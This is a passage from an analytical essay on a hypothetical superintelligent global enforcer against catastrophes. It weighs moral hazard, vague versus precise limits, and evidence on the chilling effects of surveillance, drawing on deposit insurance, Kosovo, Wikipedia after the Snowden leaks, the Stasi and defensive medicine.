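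In the example, an enforcer that stepped in at 50 to stop the laboratory from reaching 60 would move the laboratory's stopping point back by the same ten units. Even with an error-free enforcer, the laboratory would stop at 32.8 instead of 42.8. If the laboratory was also unsure how early the enforcer would act, with a spread of 6, it would stop at 29.6, ten units lower than under the error-prone enforcer that waited. The restraint gap measures only part of this loss because the point of intervention has also moved back. An actor with a small gap may still have little freedom if the enforcer intervenes early.

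### Observation and the perfect-enforcement debate

An enforcer has to observe both permitted and forbidden work to tell them apart. Rich points out that impossibility structures will often collect data on conduct that falls just short of a crime, which people may have strong reasons to keep private. Companies and other government agencies would want the data too. A device that limits a car's speed, for example, could easily include a tracker that records where the car goes. People might therefore avoid permitted conduct because the enforcer was watching them, even if they trusted it never to stop them by mistake. Experiments and statistical studies have measured how often people react this way.

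Better observation would also make evasion harder. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* models a regulated firm that can redesign a violation each time the regulator detects it. More monitoring can end this cycle only once the regulator's investment passes a threshold, and below that it may just create more work. A superintelligent enforcer would probably be well above the threshold, and might come close to what lawyers call perfect enforcement, in which the authority detects or prevents every breach.

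Many legal scholars doubt that perfect enforcement is desirable. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that legislators wrote most laws expecting partial enforcement, so applying them without exception could do harm. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that perfect enforcement could also end civil disobedience and obstruct legal reform. *Inside Baseball* (2026) summarises earlier scholars who argued that emergencies call for human judgement and that social and economic life depends on some routine rule-breaking.

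These objections have less force against a narrow mandate. Nobody needs the freedom to release an engineered virus, and governments could write a new mandate assuming that the enforcer would apply it every time. The objections have more force against duties such as preventing extortion or stopping dangerous AI training, because people may reasonably disagree about where to set the limit. Somebody who breaks a bad rule without causing harm gives others evidence that it is too strict, and they would never get that evidence if nobody could break the rule.

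Even a clear rule may differ from what a machine enforces. *Inside Baseball* finds a deliberate gap between the written rule for balls and strikes and the one the automated system enforces. Players can learn the machine's version from repeated calls, but an enforcer that acted once in several decades would give laboratories very few decisions to learn from.

In a newspaper article quoted in Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times*, Rich himself calls perfect prevention permissible for strict-liability crimes, which require no proof of a guilty mind. For most other offences, he considers the threat to freedom too great. Although he does not believe people have a right to commit crimes, he believes they have a right to freedom of thought, including criminal thoughts.

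The enforcer could stop an army from crossing a border, because troop movements are enough to establish the breach. But the same experiment may help develop a vaccine or a weapon, depending on what the people involved intend. To judge such cases accurately, the enforcer would have to infer their intentions from what they wrote and said. A virologist who knew this might avoid discussing certain ideas with colleagues, even if she had no plan to test them.

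## Moral hazard and the enforcer's reasons to keep its limits vague

A global enforcer of last resort can make a virologist more careful than she needs to be, as when she avoids certain conversations. It could also make her careless, since she has less reason to pay for a second airlock if the enforcer would contain any escaped virus. Authorities that rescue people have long worried about this moral hazard, and one of their usual remedies is to leave people unsure whether help will come. An enforcer might therefore have a reason to keep its limits vague, even though vagueness widens the restraint gap.

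### Banks that expect a rescue

Much of the evidence on moral hazard comes from deposit insurance. A government promises to repay savers if their bank fails. This keeps them from all rushing to withdraw their money at the first rumour of trouble, but it also gives them less reason to care what the bank does with that money.

Suppose a bank's owners put in 5 and its insured depositors put in 95, and ignore interest. Safe loans would return 103, leaving the owners 8 after they repay the depositors. A gamble would return either 120 or 70, with equal odds. Its average return is only 95, less than the bank invested. But the owners keep 25 if it succeeds, and the insurer covers the shortfall if it fails, so they prefer the gamble, which is worth 12.5 to them on average. Uninsured depositors who expected this would demand the whole 120 if the gamble succeeded, to make up for getting only 70 if it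 failed, and the owners would gain nothing by gambling.

A central bank faces a similar problem as lender of last resort, when it lends to banks that can't borrow elsewhere in a panic. Creditors have less reason to monitor a bank if they expect the central bank to save it.

Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where the insurance covered more, where the government ran it, where institutions were weak and where banks could set their own interest rates.

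Causation could partly run the other way, since a country with weak banks has more reason to insure deposits. Later work makes this less likely to explain the whole pattern. Calomiris and Chen (2018), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, model the international influences on countries' decisions to adopt and extend insurance, which presumably depend less on the state of a country's own banks. They still find that more generous insurance led banks to hold riskier assets. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) cites similar results from single countries. American banks took more risks after deposit insurance began in 1933, and Bolivian banks' internal ratings show that they made riskier loans once they had it.

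The finding about weak institutions matters most for the comparison with an enforcer. Good supervisors can restrain an insured bank, but an enforcer with a narrow mandate would leave supervising laboratories to national governments, many of which are weak. Even strong governments might cut their inspection budgets if they thought the enforcer would catch whatever the inspectors missed, just as insured depositors stop watching their banks.

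### A laboratory that relies on the enforcer

Suppose an escaped virus would cost a laboratory 100 in damages and lost work. The chance of an escape is 10 per cent with ordinary containment and 1 per cent with better containment, which costs 6. Better containment reduces the expected loss by 9, so the laboratory buys it. If an enforcer stops a share r of all escapes before they do any damage, better containment reduces the expected loss by only 9(1 − r), and the laboratory no longer buys it once r is above a third.

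| Share of escapes the enforcer stops | Better containment? | Chance of a damaging escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1% |
| 30% | Yes | 0.7% |
| 50% | No | 5% |
| 90% | No | 1% |
| 99% | No | 0.1% |

An enforcer that stops between a third and nine-tenths of escapes makes the world more dangerous than it would be with no enforcer. A superintelligent enforcer would presumably stop more than nine-tenths, and the laboratory's neglect would then offset only part of the benefit.

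The danger is that everyone would come to depend on the enforcer. If it then broke down, the chance of a damaging escape would be 10 per cent, not the 1 per cent that people had achieved by themselves. Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to cede control within 200 years, and by then few people might know how to run a secure laboratory.

### Rebels who hoped for NATO

In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, the political scientist Alan Kuperman (2008) applies the idea of moral hazard to war. In 2005, the UN General Assembly endorsed a responsibility to protect people from genocide and ethnic cleansing, by force if necessary. Kuperman argues that most such violence is a state's retaliation against a group whose members have taken up arms. The prospect of rescue makes rebellion less dangerous and more likely to succeed, so it encourages some rebellions that would otherwise be suicidal.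 The rescue often comes too late to prevent the retaliation.

One of Kuperman's two cases is Kosovo, a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. The Albanians suffered severe discrimination but avoided violence for most of the 1990s. In 1998, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) began a full-scale rebellion. Its leaders told him they had expected the Serbs to take revenge on civilians and had known they could not win alone. One commander said their attacks had no military value. An Albanian negotiator recalled a foreign diplomat telling him that the outside world would stay away until Kosovo passed a "quota of five thousand deaths". NATO officials repeatedly said they would not serve as the KLA's air force, but the rebels didn't believe them. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia until its forces left the province.

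Leaders who have won a war have a reason to describe it afterwards as a clever plan. Kuperman checked the rebel leaders' accounts against contemporary press reports, including one from 1993 that described the strategy almost five years before the rebels carried it out. Together, the accounts and reports are good evidence that the rebels counted on intervention, but weaker evidence that they would not have rebelled without it. The same commander told Kuperman that without international support they would have planned for a war of 10 to 15 years.

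Two Balkan wars are also too few to show how common the problem is. Kuperman himself cites a count of 268 disadvantaged ethnic groups in 1995, only 22 of which were fighting a substantial rebellion. Bellamy and Williams (2012), in *On the limits of moral hazard*, argue against giving the idea much weight as an explanation of armed conflict and mass atrocities.

Other critics doubt that "moral hazard" is the right term. Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, thinks researchers need to redefine the concept before applying it to intervention. In insurance, moral hazard usually arises because the insurer can't see how carefully its customers behave, whereas rebels fight in the open. A superintelligent enforcer could probably see both the rebellion and the missing airlock, but this would change little if its mandate required it to wait until a catastrophe was near.

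Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, accept that intervention can encourage rebellion but argue that good design can prevent most of the harm. In their model, a stronger commitment to intervene reduces atrocities on balance if the intervener is fairly neutral between the two sides and decision-makers face other penalties.

The night watchman might meet the first condition better than NATO did. It could have protected Kosovo's villages without driving out the Serbian army, so rebels who wanted independence would have gained nothing by provoking a massacre. But protecting civilians can help one side even if the protector doesn't intend it. In late 1998, an American envoy's threat of air strikes forced the Serbs into a ceasefire, and the KLA used the pause to regroup. To stay neutral, the night watchman might also have to disarm the rebels, and it would then have to police every civil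 war.

The night watchman's gentle methods could also encourage conflict. According to *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (2022), interventions that make war less destructive for everyone make conflict more likely. Because the night watchman would spare an invader's soldiers, a government would lose less in a failed invasion than it does today. The certainty of failure should still deter a government that wants territory, but one that wants attention or a better offer in negotiations might invade anyway and accept the loss of a few tanks.

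### Leaving people unsure of rescue

Central bankers have a remedy called constructive ambiguity. They decline to say in advance which banks they would save, so every bank has a reason to stay sound. The economist Xavier Freixas formalized the practice in a 1999 model in which a central bank may do best to rescue only some banks, without telling them beforehand which ones.

For the laboratory above, the enforcer would have to keep the expected chance of rescue below a third. If it did this honestly, it would let viruses spread after at least two in three escapes, which defeats its purpose. It could instead bluff by threatening to let viruses spread and then always stopping them, but the first rescue would expose the bluff.

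Human authorities already have this problem. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can deposit insurance prevent a new banking crisis?* (2014), 72 per cent of the crisis countries extended guarantees on bank liabilities after the financial crisis of 2008, and some guaranteed all bank debt. Bankers who saw this would be right to doubt the next refusal. Kuperman adds that moral hazard can arise even when a rescue is only likely. For instance, lenders take more risks with shaky governments because the International Monetary Fund often bails those governments out, though it never guarantees that it will.

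Ambiguity about rescue can discourage risk-taking only if the authority is sometimes willing to let the disaster happen. A central bank can meet this condition by letting a small bank fail, but an enforcer whose whole mandate is to stop catastrophes cannot let a small pandemic run its course.

### A vague line or a stricter one

An enforcer could promise to stop every catastrophe and still be vague about what counts as one. The usual argument for vagueness is that a precise threshold lets adversaries operate safely just below it. Kuperman observes that states sometimes keep their violence just under the level they expect to trigger intervention. In 1998, Serbian forces killed people in Kosovo at about a hundredth of the rate seen in Bosnia in 1992, apparently to avoid provoking NATO. If NATO had published a number, Serbian forces could have killed up to it, and the rebel Kosovo Liberation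 Army would have known how many deaths would bring NATO in. Kuperman himself proposes that outsiders should not help rebels unless the state's retaliation is "grossly disproportionate", a threshold nobody can calculate in advance. Governments that negotiate with states near the nuclear threshold also have to choose between precise and vague limits. Chinese officials have used vague limits to make people censor themselves.

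But an enforcer that wants people to stop sooner can draw a stricter line. In the earlier example, a laboratory that thought the line was near 60 stopped at 39.6. A clear line at 40 would stop it in almost the same place and spare it a 2 per cent chance of ruin. Vagueness is therefore justified only if it has some advantage over a stricter clear line.

Lang (2016), in *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen*, finds a reason to keep legal limits vague. A clear line treats everybody on the same side of it alike, however much or little they stand to gain. Lang's main example is a European competition rule that exempts exclusive deals between firms with market shares below 30 per cent. Firms can't be sure how the European Commission will define the market. A firm with a 25 per cent share and little to gain may therefore drop a deal, while one with 35 per cent and a lot to gain may go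 ahead. If the Commission has put the threshold in the right place, both changes are improvements on average.

In one of Lang's numerical examples, projects are worth anything from 0 to 600 to the firm and do varying amounts of harm to others. The authority draws the line at 300 of harm, and the penalty for crossing it is 600. If the line is clear, every project below it goes ahead, even one that does 200 of harm and is worth only 50. The line becomes vague if the authority's measurement of harm may be off by up to 300 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A project that does 200 of harm then has a one in three chance of the penalty, so the expected penalty is 200. One that does 400 of harm has a two in three chance, so the expected penalty is 400. Because the expected penalty now equals the harm, firms go ahead only when a project is worth more to them than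 the harm it does to others.

Total welfare rises by 30 per cent in this case, and by up to 305 per cent in other versions of the example. Lang notes that the penalty does not generally match the harm this closely, and proves only that a limited amount of uncertainty is beneficial.

This advantage mostly disappears for an enforcer against catastrophe. Lang's uncertainty helps partly because it lets the people with the most to gain cross the line, but a terrorist who badly wants an engineered virus is someone the enforcer must stop. The penalty also has to be in proportion. If it were 60,000 instead of 600, the project that does 200 of harm would face an expected penalty of 20,000, and no firm would attempt it. The authority could move the line up to compensate, but the range in which valuable and worthless projects were treated differently would shrink from 600 units of harm to about 6. With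 sanctions as large as a superintelligence could impose, Lang's expected penalty would work almost like a sharp line.

*Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) makes a related argument about negligence law, where it calls uncertainty a "valuable lubricant". Courts ask how much care a reasonable person would take, although care costs some people much more than others. If everyone knew the exact standard, people with different costs would all take just that much care. Random errors by the courts lead people who find care expensive to take somewhat less and others to take somewhat more.

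Uncertainty about what counts as reasonable also leads people to judge partly by their own situation. Managers of a modern laboratory that can seal its rooms cheaply will assume that others can too and expect a strict standard, while managers of a laboratory in an old building will expect a lenient one. This is useful for ordinary accidents, because each laboratory takes roughly the amount of care that makes sense for it. With dangerous viruses it could be disastrous, because the leaky old building would get the least protection.

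### What a superintelligent enforcer would gain from vagueness

Human governments often have simpler motives for being vague. A government that names an exact line may have to fight over a trivial breach or look weak. A superintelligent enforcer could act with almost no effort or risk, so it would not need an excuse for doing nothing.

Vagueness can also hide a weakness. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model a small state that may have weapons of mass destruction and refuses inspections. A stronger state hesitates to attack because it can't rule them out. Since this doubt deters attack partly as real weapons would, the small state has less reason to acquire any, and the stronger state may benefit as well.

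The enforcer would be in the stronger state's position, with little to hide except gaps in its surveillance. If it couldn't reliably detect a virus made in a garage, it would do better not to say so. That is a reason to keep its surveillance methods secret, but it could still publish exactly what it forbids, as tax authorities publish the tax code but not how they choose whom to audit.

A more serious reason to keep the limits vague is that nobody can list every route to catastrophe in advance. A precise mandate drafted around known viruses might not cover a new kind of organism. Human legislators use vague words to cover such gaps because new laws take years. A superintelligent enforcer would need less vagueness than a legislature because it could revise its limits within minutes of noticing a gap and warn whoever was about to exploit it.

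However, the power to redraw the line at once would create its own uncertainty. A laboratory that works at 55 under a published line of 60 has to consider whether the line will drop. If there is a one in twenty chance each year that the enforcer will move it below 55, a ten-year project has a 40 per cent chance of ending up over the line. The enforcer could limit this uncertainty by giving several years' notice of ordinary changes and keeping immediate ones for emergencies, but someone would have to define an emergency.

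The best argument for precision is that it makes a promise easier to check. In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller conclude that red lines can help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and they favour lines precise enough for both sides to recognise a breach. If the line is vague, a state can claim that it hasn't crossed it, and the government that made the threat can accept the claim to avoid a fight. The threat is weaker because both sides know this beforehand.

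People would have little doubt that a superintelligent enforcer could carry out its threats, but they would doubt whether it would leave them alone if they complied. If it had published a limit of 60 and then stopped a laboratory at 45, everyone could see that it had broken its word. If it had forbidden only "unreasonable risk", it could call 45 unreasonable, and then 35 at the next laboratory. Lang, who does not recommend deliberately ambiguous rules, warns that uncertainty can make an authority less accountable and so make corruption harder to deter. This warning matters more for an enforcer that cannot be outvoted or replaced than for a competition agency.

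Publishing a line would not be enough to make it believable. Governments make their commitments believable by letting courts, voters or allies punish them for backing out, but none of these could punish a superintelligence. The commitment would have to be built into the system, and outsiders would have to be able to check it, as the great powers would in the night-watchman proposal. A laboratory that doubted those checks might stay far below even a precise line.

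### Timid and careless at once

The same laboratory can be too timid about its research and too careless about containment. It limits its research because it is unsure where the enforcer's limits lie, and it skimps on containment if it expects the enforcer to stop more than a third of escapes. Making the limits vaguer would lead the laboratory to restrict its research further without improving its containment.

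The two reactions can also occur in different parties facing the same authority. In Darfur, a region of Sudan where rebels took up arms in 2003, fear of foreign intervention pressed the Sudanese government into signing a deal it disliked, according to African Arguments' *R2P in Theory and Politics (3)* (2009). The hope of intervention encouraged the rebels to hold out for more. A clearer threat of intervention might have increased both the government's fear and the rebels' hopes.

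Charging for rescues would deal with carelessness more directly than vagueness does. If the laboratory had to pay 100 for every escape, including those that the enforcer stopped, better containment would again save it 9, so it would again spend 6 on it. The enforcer would only have to report each escape, and a national court could charge the laboratory. But this works only if the laboratory can pay. If it had only 20 to lose, better containment would save it just 1.8, so it would accept the risk, like the bank's owners who had put in only 5. Governments require banks to hold more of their own capital for this reason, and they would have to require something similar of laboratories, such as insurance or a minimum standard of containment.

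## Experiments and statistical studies of surveillance and unclear liability

A virologist who drops a subject because the enforcer might be listening is censoring herself, although nobody has forbidden the conversation. The idea that observation alone can have this effect goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who designed a prison called the panopticon in the late eighteenth century. Its cells formed a ring around a tower, from which an inspector could see into every cell. The prisoners couldn't see him, so they would have to behave as if he were always there. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault treated the panopticon as a model of modern power. He argued that people who know they may be watched come to police themselves, so the authority needs little force.

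Studies of surveillance mostly test Bentham's idea, in which prisoners know the rules but not whether anyone is in the tower. Studies of doctors who fear lawsuits come closer to the problem facing the laboratory in the model of over-compliance. The laboratory assumes that the enforcer is watching but doesn't know exactly what is forbidden.

The Intercept (2016), an American news site, wrote that several studies had shown how mass surveillance "crushes free expression and free thought". *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016), a legal study, recounts how American courts have been harder to persuade. In 1972, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's collection of data on civilians because a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm. In 2013, it dismissed a challenge to surveillance by America's electronic spying agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), partly because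 the claimed harm was too speculative. Even Schauer, who set out the classic theory of chilling effects, admitted that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Testing them would require counting the things people did not say or read, and asking people is a poor substitute because anyone can claim to have felt a chill.

### Reminders that someone is watching

An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by choosing whom to remind of surveillance. In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors what people do online. She then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to respond to it. She wanted to know whether surveillance strengthens the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they are in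 the minority keep quiet and so make their opinion look rarer than it is.

The result depended on what participants thought of surveillance, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. Supporters spoke up more when they believed most people agreed with them, and less when they believed most people didn't. Those who merely tolerated surveillance reacted the same way, but less strongly. These two groups made up most of the sample. Opponents did not follow the pattern. This is odd if the participants were afraid of the NSA, because the people with the least complaint against the agency changed their behavior the most.

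The experiment measured what people said they would do about one invented post, a few minutes after the reminder. The sample was also small for such a complicated result. Dividing 255 people by whether they saw the reminder and by three attitudes to surveillance leaves about forty in each group. Stoycheff could assign the reminder at random but not the attitudes, so supporters of surveillance may just care more about fitting in.

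Other psychologists have tested whether people react reflexively to being watched, in which case even a picture of eyes on the wall might change their behaviour. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) pooled earlier experiments and found no evidence that such pictures make people more generous. One of its two analyses covered 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, according to The Psychologist. A field study, *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018), also found no effect.

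But Dear and colleagues, in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), pooled 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and found that images of eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35 per cent. Both findings could be right, since people may worry more about getting caught than about looking mean. Or the 35 per cent could be too high, because journals more readily publish experiments that find an effect. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle concedes that the effect has proved fragile in the laboratory games where researchers first documented it, but argues that repeating those games provides little evidence about his own, rather different study. Northover answers that anyone who claims an effect under special conditions should be able to reproduce it repeatedly in large samples.

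This dispute matters less for a global enforcer than it might seem. Nobody believes that a poster of eyes can punish them, so a null result does not show that people would ignore a watcher who could. A fall in antisocial behaviour does not show a chilling effect either, because the experimenters did not measure whether the eyes also made people give up something harmless.

### Control that makes people do less

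Control can also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired participants as a principal and an agent. The agent chose how much to contribute to the principal, at a cost to himself, but the principal could first set a minimum. A selfish agent would give only what he had to, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have set a minimum.

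Most agents contributed less when the principal set a minimum. For example, an agent who would freely have given 20 points might give 10 after the principal insisted on at least 5. Many of those who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. *Distrust* (2004), an earlier version of the study, reports that most principals set no minimum and that these principals received more on average. The loss from control did not rise steadily with the minimum, because a high enough minimum makes up for the lost goodwill.

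In that game, one person chose to control a specific other person. A limit that applied to every laboratory in the world would be less insulting, at least until the enforcer started inspecting some laboratories more closely than others.

In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) tested an outside rule that applied to a whole group. Villagers in rural Colombia had to decide how much time to spend gathering firewood in a shared forest. More gathering earned each villager more but damaged the local water supply. Without a rule, the villagers held back somewhat for the sake of the group. The experimenters then imposed a limit and enforced it weakly. Under standard theory, even weak enforcement should have made the group better off. But the villagers began to think more about their own earnings and less about the others, and the group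 was no better off.

The Colombian rule changed people's motives, although moral hazard can arise without such a change. If laboratories reacted similarly, scientists who now refuse dangerous projects from a sense of duty might start asking only whether the enforcer would stop them. However, the Colombian rule failed partly because it was weakly enforced. A superintelligent enforcer would reliably enforce its own limits, so the danger would be greatest for the professional norms and national safety rules that it left others to enforce.

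### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents revealed PRISM, a programme that collected people's data from internet companies. American law had not changed, but millions of people learned that the government might be able to see what they looked up.

Penney studied views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He took the subjects from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. People opened these articles more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Their combined monthly views fell by 19 per cent, from an average of 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterwards.

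A simple comparison of averages can't distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline, so Penney fitted the equation

views = a + b · t + c · A + d · s

where t is the month, A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 after them, and s is the number of months since. The coefficient c gives the sudden change in June 2013, and d gives any change in the monthly trend. He also controlled for the total traffic to English Wikipedia.

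| Articles | Sudden fall in monthly views | As a share of views in May 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 853,586 | 29% | Still rising slightly |
| The same without the one on Hamas | 540,318 | 18% | Falling by 33,226 a month |
| The 31 most sensitive | 262,075 | 27% | Falling |
| 25 on security agencies, for comparison | 1,099 | Almost none | Rising |

The evidence for a lasting chill thus depends on leaving out a single article, the one on the Palestinian militant group Hamas. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had 1.2 million in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were at war. July 2014 is near the end of Penney's data, so the spike pulls the later trend upwards. Penney has a good reason to leave the article out, but the news also affects interest in the other 47 subjects, and he made no similar adjustment for them.

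Penney also asked 415 internet users to rate the subjects. One question asked how likely they would be to avoid a subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average answer was 2.62. Penney finds this noteworthy because it was higher than their other ratings, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3.

Penney's results became evidence when he supplied a statistical analysis for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA. The Justice Department hired a statistician to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, argues that views peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before PRISM became public. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may explain the peak. When Salzberg ran Penney's model on each article separately, the estimated effects were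 the same, but some were no longer statistically significant. In data through 2018, he found no long-term decline from the level before the leaks.

Salzberg further objects that the articles on security agencies are a poor comparison, because their traffic behaved differently even before June 2013. Penney's own figures support this objection, since views of the sensitive articles had been rising while views of the comparison articles had shown no clear trend. Penney replied that adding the articles together is appropriate for measuring the overall effect, and that judging trends by eye can mislead.

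Salzberg and Penney worked for opposing sides of the case, but the early decline is still a serious problem for Penney's account. The bombing can't explain the whole difference between the averages, though, because April 2013 would have needed about nine million extra views, more than three times the usual monthly total. Public interest in terrorism might also have been fading for reasons unrelated to the NSA, and traffic counts can't distinguish readers who were afraid to open an article from readers who had lost interest.

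Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, offer a partial check using Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in eleven countries and had people rate how sensitive each one was. Searches fell for terms that users thought might get them into trouble with the American government. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the fall at about 5 per cent, much less than on Wikipedia. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite and said it had appeared only in the United States, but the 2015 version of the paper reports it across countries.

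Fading interest is a less likely explanation here than for Wikipedia, because the ratings let the authors compare risky search terms with harmless ones over the same months. But Google's public data show only relative search volumes, and people might have taken their riskier questions to another search engine instead of giving up the subject. If a global enforcer watched every search engine, they couldn't do this, so more of them might drop the subject.

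### Fear or conformity

Penney has since changed his explanation of why people hold back. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, describes the traditional theory as predicting an Orwellian repression of speech across society. In his book *Chilling Effects* (2025), Penney instead proposes a conformity theory, in which people who feel watched or threatened and are unsure how to behave do what they think others expect of them. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects in the Digital Age* (2026) quotes him as calling this tendency "deeply ingrained in our psychology through evolutionary processes".

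Conformity explains Stoycheff's results better than fear does. Someone who wants to fit in has a reason to speak more freely when other Facebook users agree with her, but someone afraid of the NSA has little reason to. Conformity explains the Wikipedia results less well, because people usually read an encyclopedia alone and nobody else would notice if they skipped the article on dirty bombs. A person can follow a social norm in private, but worry about a government record is the simpler explanation.

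The two theories predict different patterns of restraint under an enforcer. If fear holds laboratories back, a clear line would free most of them, as in the model. If conformity holds them back, laboratories in the same field will behave alike. A virologist might have written permission for an experiment and still drop it because none of her colleagues would work on the subject. Conformity could also weaken restraint, since other laboratories might follow a few respected ones that worked close to the line.

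### Informers in East Germany

Surveillance can affect people long after it ends. The Stasi, the East German secret police, recruited ordinary citizens to inform on their colleagues, friends and neighbours. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares parts of East Germany with different numbers of informers per capita.

The Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful or poor, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The study therefore compared neighbouring areas on opposite sides of Stasi district borders. Some district offices recruited more intensively than others, so similar towns a few miles apart could have quite different numbers of informers. The study also used features of the Stasi's administration to isolate differences that did not come from local conditions.

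After German reunification in 1990, people in areas the Stasi had watched more heavily had less trust in one another and in institutions. They also had lower incomes, were less likely to be self-employed and were more likely to be unemployed. The lower rate of self-employment fits the idea that surveillance taught people not to take the initiative. But the Stasi also ruined careers and imprisoned people, and many East Germans later learned that a friend had informed on them. The study measures the combined effect of all this, so it can't show how much of the damage came from self-restraint. A machine that did its own watching would give people less reason to suspect their neighbours, unless it also encouraged them to report one another.

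### Doctors who cannot be sued

Few people in these studies faced a definite sanction, but doctors do, because patients can sue them for negligence. The legal standard of reasonable care is vague. Like the safety officer in the earlier example, a doctor bears part of the loss if something goes wrong, while somebody else usually pays for an extra test. Economists use the term "defensive medicine" for tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits.

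The effect of liability on doctors is hard to measure because nearly all patients can sue. Most earlier researchers studied limited reforms, such as caps on damages, but *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* points out that it is unclear how far these change a doctor's sense of the risk. The American military's health system offers a sharper contrast. In the years that *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) covers, active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital. Their spouses and children could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital.

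Service members are younger and fitter than most patients, so their care might be cheaper anyway. Frakes and Gruber therefore compared them with family members in both military and civilian hospitals. Suppose a stay in a military hospital costs $9,000 for a service member and $10,000 for a family member, while in a civilian hospital it costs $9,500 and $10,000. The gap is $1,000 where service members can't sue and $500 where they can, so immunity accounts for the other $500. Patients might still choose their hospital according to how ill they are, so Frakes and Gruber also used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which forced patients to go elsewhere.

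Frakes and Gruber found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients. RevCycleIntelligence, a trade publication, reports that the effect was larger for diagnostic procedures and in states that did not cap damages for pain and suffering. Both differences are what one would expect if doctors were protecting themselves from lawsuits, although Frakes and Gruber call their evidence only suggestive.

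The figure may understate how strongly doctors react to liability. Claims against military hospitals go to the government, so the doctors there don't pay damages themselves. They also treat patients who can sue alongside patients who can't, and may use the same routine for both. Some of the extra tests, though, may have prevented harm too rare for the study to detect.

This 5 per cent is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring a restraint gap, here in the form of excessive care. It is much smaller than the gaps in the model, where a laboratory with a moderately good idea of where the line was still gave up a third of the scale it could have reached. But a doctor loses almost nothing by ordering one more scan and rarely loses her career by ordering one too few. A laboratory that must choose between abandoning a project and risking ruin has much more to lose either way, so the 5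 per cent can't be scaled up to estimate its restraint gap.

### Other watchers

| Setting | Authority | What people had to fear | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook experiment | NSA | Nothing definite | Measured only within minutes |
| Wikipedia and Google | NSA | Suspicion or investigation | Months at most, or disputed |
| East Germany | Stasi | Prison or a ruined career | Years after the Stasi had gone |
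| Military hospitals | Courts | A claim for negligence | As long as patients could sue |

The longest-lasting effect of surveillance comes from the most abusive authority. The NSA had hidden its programmes from the public, and the US Army's files on civilians had already led to a case before the Supreme Court. Someone who avoided reading about dirty bombs in 2013 could reasonably worry that an official would mistake curiosity for a plot, or misuse the record of their reading years later. An enforcer that distinguished curiosity from intent, and did nothing else with what it saw, would give people less to fear. They would have to take this on trust at first, because the enforcer would have no track record.

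Human watchers also have limits that reassure people. An American who looked up a suspicious term could assume, usually correctly, that the NSA had no time to read about him. A superintelligent enforcer could watch everyone closely at once, so the studies could understate its effect as easily as overstate it.

The NSA's programmes also became public through a leak, so the Wikipedia and Google figures reflect people's shock at discovering secret surveillance. The great powers would negotiate the night watchman's mandate openly, and people who had accepted it might be less alarmed. But they would not necessarily speak more freely. In Stoycheff's experiment, the people who accepted surveillance were the ones who kept quiet when they thought the majority disagreed.

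## Case studies of industries and legislatures that expect to be overruled

The doctors and Wikipedia readers in those studies mostly acted alone, and they couldn't bargain with the authority they feared. Industries and parliaments usually know who might overrule them. They have lawyers to estimate how likely that is, and they can offer something in return for being left alone. Most research on the shadow of hierarchy is about organisations like these.

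### Recycling under the threat of a law

Around 2000, European makers of PVC, the plastic in many pipes and window frames, set a target of recycling 200,000 tonnes of it by 2010. The paper industry promised a recycling rate of 56 per cent. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, asked whether firms make such promises only under the threat of legislation, and whether they also need that threat to keep them.

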